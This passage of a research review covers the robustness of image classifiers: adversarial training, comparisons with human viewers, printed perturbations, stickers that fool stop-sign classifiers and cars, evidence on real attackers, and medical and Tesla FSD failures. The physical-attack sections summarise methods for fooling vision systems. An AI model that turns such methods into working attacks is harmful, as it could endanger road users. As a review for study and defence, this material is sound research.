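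- The spurious feature agreed with the label only moderately often. The gain then occurred over a wide range of separabilities.
- The spurious feature nearly always agreed with the label, but the core feature was easier to separate.

Their formula for the new classifier suggests why. If both features have the same spread, an ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts roughly the same amount from each feature's weight, which shrinks the smaller weight by a larger proportion. For example, if the core weight is 2 and the spurious weight is 1, subtracting 0.1 from each leaves 1.9 and 0.9, so the classifier relies relatively less on the spurious feature. If the spurious weight is larger, the same subtraction makes the classifier rely relatively more on it. An ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, so it doesn't reduce the classifier's relative reliance on the spurious feature.

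Wang and colleagues got similar results on synthetic data, including when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step. They did not test on photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure the separability of a background or an object's shape in a real image classifier. Their analysis could explain why Moayeri and colleagues' ℓ∞ networks gave mixed results, but it can't predict which image classifiers would benefit.

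### Attacks on images that have already shifted

A network may also lose its resistance to attacks when the images themselves change. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured robust accuracy under 23 shifts in the images and six kinds of attack not used in training. They attacked the shifted images and counted how many the network still classified correctly.

Some loss of robust accuracy under shift is unavoidable, because a model's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its accuracy on the same images without the attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested classified 72.7% of foggy images correctly, so its robust accuracy on those images can be at most 72.7%. Li, Wang and colleagues studied 706 robust models and found that robust accuracy fell severely under shift. But models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary test images usually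 had higher robust accuracy on shifted ones too, and for many shifts the relationship was almost perfectly linear.

RobustBench had earlier reported such a relationship for only three shifts, using 39 CIFAR-10 models. The larger study suggests that robust accuracy on ordinary images is also a reasonable basis for choosing a model to withstand attacks on shifted images. But that model won't necessarily be unusually accurate on unattacked shifted images.

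### Effects of each intervention

The table lists the effect of each training method on each failure, compared with ordinary training.

| Training method | Failure | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, usual budget | Crafted perturbations within the budget | Help | Mądry and colleagues |
| Adversarial, usual budget | Noise and most blur on CIFAR-10 | Help | Yin and colleagues |
| Adversarial, usual budget | Fog and low contrast | Harm | Yin and colleagues |
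| Adversarial, usual budget | New Flickr photographs, allowing for ordinary accuracy | No clear effect | Taori and colleagues |
| Adversarial, usual budget | Worst of several neighbouring video frames | Harm, despite a smaller drop than expected | Taori and colleagues |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | Mismatched backgrounds | Harm | Moayeri and colleagues |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | Mismatched backgrounds | No clear effect | Moayeri and colleagues |
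| Adversarial, small budget | Average of corruptions on CIFAR-10 | Help | Kireev and colleagues |
| Adversarial, small budget | Average of corruptions on 100 ImageNet classes | Little or no help | Kireev and colleagues |
| AdvProp | Average of corruptions on ImageNet | Help | Xie and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise | Crafted perturbations | Moderate help | Ford and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise | Noise | Help | Yin and colleagues |
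| Gaussian noise | Fog and low contrast | Harm | Yin and colleagues |
| Noise with fog's spectrum | Fog | Harm | Yin and colleagues |
| AutoAugment | Most corruptions, including fog and low contrast | Help | Yin and colleagues |
| Ten common perturbations | Crafted perturbations | No clear effect | Laugros and colleagues |
| AugMix | Photographs in ImageNet-A | Slight help | Hendrycks and colleagues |
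| DeepAugment with AugMix | Paintings and other renditions, allowing for ordinary accuracy | Help | Taori and colleagues |
| More diverse training images | New photographs and renditions, allowing for ordinary accuracy | Help | Fang and colleagues |

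## Comparisons with human viewers

Almost all error rates in this field depend on human judgement. For example, a network that labels an altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich" is wrong only because people still see a bus.

Researchers testing whether adversarial examples also fool people cannot define the correct label as whatever viewers say, because then no image could ever fool them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore used the label people had given the unaltered image. They kept their changes to the image small enough that someone with unlimited time would generally still give the same label.

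### Perturbed images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues could not compute a gradient for a person, so they relied on perturbations made for neural networks transferring to people. They optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, and added a layer in front of the networks to imitate how the eye blurs anything away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was four times the usual limit and large enough for people to notice.

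Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short any further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The pictures came in four versions:

- an unaltered picture of one of the two classes;
- the same picture, perturbed towards the other class;
- the same picture with that perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but no longer lines up with the image;
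- a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes.

People who were shown an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and given only wrong answers to choose from picked "dog" more often than chance. The same happened with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage. People also made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with a medium effect size (Cohen's d = 0.66).

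Some of those extra errors may have occurred because a strong perturbation that lined up with a cat's face hid the features that identify it as a cat. When people had unlimited time to tell perturbed cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence, because hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat.

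Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why the perturbations mostly fail on people who can take their time. Feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may make people more robust. Or people may still be vulnerable, but to different perturbations, which attacks on networks without feedback connections do not find.

### Choosing the more cat-like of two pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and gave people unlimited time. In each trial, an online participant chose which of two nearly identical versions of a photograph looked more like, for example, a cat. Each pixel value changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The table shows how often people chose the picture that the networks favoured in the three main experiments, as a 95% confidence interval in percentage points above 50%.

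| Pictures compared | Participants | Percentage points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 |

The last experiment is the most convincing because people saw the same pair of pictures whether they were asked about cats or trucks, and their choices changed with the question. In the first experiment they might have chosen the sharper picture, and in the second the more distorted one.

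A bias of this kind is very different from a wrong classification. Someone who picks the more cat-like of two omelettes still sees two omelettes, and participants who classified single pictures made few errors even at 16 steps. At 2 steps, people in the last experiment chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If every choice either follows the perturbation or is a pure guess, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's.

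Although the effect is small, it suggests that adversarial perturbations do more than exploit the quirks of particular networks, because such quirks should not push people towards the same class. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images, which fits the idea of non-robust features. In a further experiment with 396 people, perturbations made with transformers swayed viewers more than those made with convolutional networks (d = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations also followed the edges in the picture more closely.

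Results from forced-choice experiments depend heavily on the alternatives offered. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people could often guess which label a network had given to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled which images and answers people saw, agreement with the network dropped to near chance. Both studies used much more conspicuous images than Veerabadran and colleagues did, so the criticism does not apply directly to the latter's work. But it is a reason to trust the cat-and-truck experiment, where both answers applied to the same pair of images, more than an experiment with a single list of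 options.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

In early comparisons, people recognized corrupted images much better than neural networks did. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of altered image, in 82,880 trials. Most experiments had five or six participants. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 everyday classes such as dog, car or chair.

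People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and pictures with changed colours. People were slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on noisy, blurred or rotated ones. As the noise grew stronger, people still spread their answers across all 16 classes, but ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

Training a network on one distortion let it beat people on that distortion, but the improvement did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was no better than chance on another kind of noise that looks much the same to people.

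Three years later, people had lost most of their lead over models. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes and twelve kinds of graded distortion, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The best models were more accurate than people on most datasets. Larger training sets made the biggest difference, and a vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average over all 17 datasets.

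Among five ResNet-50s, those with stronger adversarial training were less robust to random distortions, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. The same networks relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Adversarial training can therefore make a network more like people in the features it uses and its resistance to crafted changes, but less like them on corrupted images.

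### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Two viewers with equal accuracy may still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how often they are both right or both wrong, compared with what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

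Correcting for chance agreement matters because accurate viewers agree on most images anyway. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 95% of images and never fail on the same one. They still agree on 90% of images, but chance alone would give 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so κ is slightly negative, at −0.05. If each is right on 80% and they agree on 84%, chance would give 68%, so κ is 0.5.

In the 2021 experiments, even models that matched human accuracy had substantially lower error consistency with people than people had with each other. Most models, including ones trained in very different ways, failed on similar images. Training on more data brought models closer to people on many, but not all, of the datasets. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) also reports that, on distorted images, people's errors matched other people's better than almost any model's did.

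### LAION-C and vision-language models

Li and colleagues also tested people on LAION-C's six distortions. Nineteen students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 classes, in 11,400 trials. The last column gives the highest score among 18 models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
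| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The average person scored 47.0% overall, below Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), GPT-4o (54.1%) and EVA-G (67.5%). Li and colleagues report a score of 55.2% for the best human observer, but each student saw only two of the six distortions, so this figure averages the top scores of different people.

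The models' lead comes mostly from the last three rows. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, which break up the whole picture, the best people and the best models did about equally well. When shapes or stickers cover the object, some models may rely on the background, so their higher scores on those images are weak evidence that they recognise objects better than people do.

Error consistency between people and models was at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But they had only one human answer for each image, so they could not measure how consistent people were with one another. That consistency may also be well below 1.

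More recent studies compare people with vision-language models on other tasks. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares models' descriptions of photographs with people's. Newer models overlook, misidentify and invent fewer objects than older ones did, but they still sometimes rely on different parts of the picture than people do. *DistortBench* (2026) tests recognition of the distortion instead of the object. People recognised the smeared look of an over-denoised picture 83.3% of the time, compared with an average of 26.2% for the models. However, the 256 pictures cover 27 distortions, so the human score for each distortion is based on only a handful of pictures.

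### Trained labellers on ImageNetV2

Humans kept their lead over neural networks for longer on new photographs. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people also do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. Five of the researchers spent weeks learning the 1,000 classes, with special drills for dogs, insects and monkeys. They then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in mixed order, without knowing which set each image came from. Any valid label counted as correct, because about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one.

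| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
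| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Every model lost 5 to 8 points on the new photographs, while no labeller's score changed by more than one. Three of the labellers had seen the test images at least six months earlier, but D and E had not, and their scores were just as stable. Each score has a sampling error of one or two points, so people may lose slightly more than the table shows, though hardly as much as the models.

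Engstrom and colleagues had found that online workers were less likely to accept ImageNetV2's images as examples of their class. The two results are compatible, because a picture can be a poor example of a class and still be recognisable to someone who has studied the class and has half a minute to look at it.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the models' drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to its larger share of images with several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues' scoring already allows for such images, which roughly halves the usual drop of 11 to 14 points. Their models all predate CLIP, which loses less accuracy on ImageNetV2, so the remaining gap between models and people may now be smaller.

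People and models also had difficulty with mostly different images. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in a larger collection misclassified the same 27, of which 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two images were in both groups.

### How far each gap has closed

Models have caught up with people on many corrupted images but not on images altered to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 74% for the network under attack. That network was trained specifically to resist such attacks, whereas the models that overtook people on distorted images mostly just had more training data.

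The adversarial comparison is the less fair of the two, because attackers design perturbations to fool networks rather than people. Veerabadran and colleagues' figures of 52% and 85.3% come closer to a fair test, because the perturbations were computed from the gradients of other networks, not the one compared with people. But that network was still much more like those other networks than a brain is.

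Viewing time also affects the result. Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures for 200 milliseconds so that feedback in the brain would not give people an advantage over networks that process an image in one pass. A model that beats people under these conditions may not beat them when they can look for longer. This is less of a concern for LAION-C, which gave people 2.5 seconds per image, but Shankar and colleagues' labellers took a median of 26 seconds and could consult example photographs and their own written guide.

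Training matters most when the classes are hard to tell apart. Few people can distinguish ImageNet's 118 dog breeds without practice, so a low score may reflect ignorance of the names more than poor vision. This is why the laboratory studies used 16 everyday classes. The estimate that people can classify about 90% of ImageNet-A also comes from students who had memorised its classes. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether untrained people would be equally stable on ImageNetV2.

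The choice of images can reverse a comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and others, who cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small cut lowered human recognition by 71 percentage points but machine recognition by only 14. When the crops were based on a machine's failures instead, the machine showed the larger drop. Likewise, people will look more robust on images selected or crafted to fool networks than on images designed to fool people.

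In a 2020 experiment described by Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as predicted, although the changes were easy to see. Such a network is the nearest substitute so far for a gradient through the human visual system. Attacks on people therefore still depend on transfer from an imperfect model, and a better model might sway people on more than 52% of trials without larger changes.

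## Evidence from systems in use

Experiments show how classifiers can fail, but not which kind of failure harms people in practice. Answering that requires separating demonstrations, in which researchers arrange the conditions to show that a system can fail, from incidents, in which a system fails in ordinary use or someone makes it fail for gain or out of malice. Researchers have demonstrated crafted attacks on printed pictures, road signs and commercial cars. As of 2026, however, there appears to be no publicly confirmed incident in which an attacker caused harm with a computed perturbation. There are recorded crashes in glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian, but nobody has established how much a vision model's error contributed.

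### Printed pictures, patches and road signs

Attackers who cannot feed pixel values directly into a classifier have to change something in front of its camera. To test whether adversarial perturbations survive being photographed, Kurakin and colleagues printed unaltered and altered ImageNet pictures, photographed the pages with a phone, and classified the cropped photos with Inception v3. The table gives accuracy for a perturbation budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack.

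| Attack | Altered images, original files | Altered images, photographed | Unaltered images, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The single-step attack worked as well on photographs as on the original files. The attack aimed at the least likely class was the most effective on the files but the least effective on the photographs, probably because printing and photographing destroy fine perturbations more easily than coarse ones. An attacker can choose which picture to show. When the researchers used only pictures that the single-step attack had already turned into confident errors, accuracy on the photographs was 5.1%. They did not control the lighting, but they pointed the camera almost straight at the page.

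Other researchers did not try to hide the change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed sticker that makes a classifier ignore the rest of the scene. With the sticker on a table, the classifier labelled a photograph of the table "toaster" with 99% confidence. The same sticker works in many scenes, so one person could design it and others could print it. Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

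The test from a moving vehicle addressed an objection by some researchers, who had argued that attacks were no concern for self-driving cars because the view of a sign keeps changing as a car moves (*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, 2018). Lu and colleagues replied to the sticker experiments with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues had attacked only a classifier, but a car also needs a detector to find the sign in the wider scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) summarises the reply as showing that the best detectors of the time withstood the stickers.

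### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions, and claims to be the first such demonstration. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got much weaker results in a larger test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from them. They had no access to the cars' software, so they reproduced three published attacks using two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

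This gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, and they tried each three times. Two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs is one reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are 20 such moments and the attack has a 90% chance of success at each, independently of the others. The sign then has only a 12% chance of staying hidden throughout. Memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign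 that isn't there, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance of success at each of the 20 moments, that attack would succeed 88% of the time.

But memory cannot explain which cars resisted the attacks, because the only car without it withstood all of them and the car that missed stop signs had it. The perturbations may not have transferred well to most of the cars' detectors.

The tests also took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than five at 25 mph. The attacks might do better in faster traffic, where the camera has less time to detect the sign. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the sign failed to appear on the car's display, so their results do not show whether a car would have driven through a junction.

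### What real attackers do

People attack spam filters and phishing detectors every day, so evidence of crafted perturbations should be easier to find there than on the road. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, argues that attackers mostly guess. In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues say they found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients when they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures.

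The researchers also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades. Attackers had thus confused the detector mainly through distribution shift, by making pages that were new to it.

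However, these pages are a poor sample for finding gradient attacks, because they include only pages the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who minimises a detector's score, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, may produce a page that the detector confidently accepts as legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

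Their other case studies suggest why attackers might not bother. A spammer on Facebook has to get past several layers of defence, and few posts reach the layer where deep learning matters most. The final decision is delayed and combines several layers, so the spammer learns little from it about any one model. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the first- and third-placed teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing and needed only 320 and 608 queries. Estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image can take about 3,000 queries.

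Attacks on machine-learning systems do happen, but *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey, found them less common than ordinary security incidents. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with practitioners, found evidence of semi-automated fraud. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and separates malicious ones from tests by academics. In one malicious case, by MITRE's account, two people in China used videos made from photographs to pass a government tax system's face-recognition check, then collected $77 million with false invoices. They replaced the camera's feed, so they did not need a small perturbation to deceive the system.

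More recent statements add little new information. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

Some attacks may also go unnoticed. An input with a well-made perturbation looks ordinary, so a company may record the result as a normal model error unless it keeps the input and examines it. Victims of fraud may prefer not to publicise it. Stickers on road signs are harder to miss because they stay in place after a crash, so the lack of known cases is better evidence that attacks on road signs are rare than that this kind of fraud is rare.

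### X-rays and eye scans

Natural shift can worsen the performance of a medical system that did well in its original tests. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

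The network may have used the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH, and a network could identify an X-ray's institution more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The original score of 0.931 therefore overstated how well the network recognised the disease, and the shortcut did not help with X-rays from Indiana. The study used stored images and no doctor relied on the answers, so it is a demonstration with real hospital data rather than an incident.

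*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes the use of a Google system in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system checked the images for retinal damage caused by diabetes. It had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests, but it did not grade photographs of poor quality. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, which made good photographs hard to take.

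When an image was rejected, the patient could be referred to a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. The harm Beede and colleagues documented was delay and extra travel, not wrong diagnoses. Refusing a bad photograph is safer than guessing, so the lighting, the quality threshold and the referral rules contributed to the problem as much as the classifier did.

### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

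In the Tesla case, by contrast, the concern is that Full Self-Driving (FSD) kept driving when its cameras had poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras, as Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

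In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In some of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

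Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) adds that NHTSA was investigating six more crashes, and that the agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The agency still described the defect as alleged.

These incidents caused real harm, but they do not isolate a vision model's error from other causes. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. That resembles the problem ImageNet-O tests, where a network answers confidently when it should not. But glare can also hide a car so completely that no model could find it in the image, however varied its training data, whereas the simulated fog in ImageNet-C usually leaves the object recognisable.

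The driver is also part of the system, and a model error might have been harmless with a clearer warning or a more attentive driver. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether Tesla's advertising implies more automation than the system has.

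The number of crashes is a poor measure of how often FSD fails. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD and without it, but a fair comparison would also require the mileage in fog or glare and the crash rate of unaided drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

Even so, these crashes were much more likely to reach a public record than an attack would be. A standing federal order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, and such reports prompted the investigation. Companies generally have no comparable duty to check misclassified inputs for perturbations. We therefore cannot infer from the lack of confirmed attacks how much rarer attacks are than natural failures.
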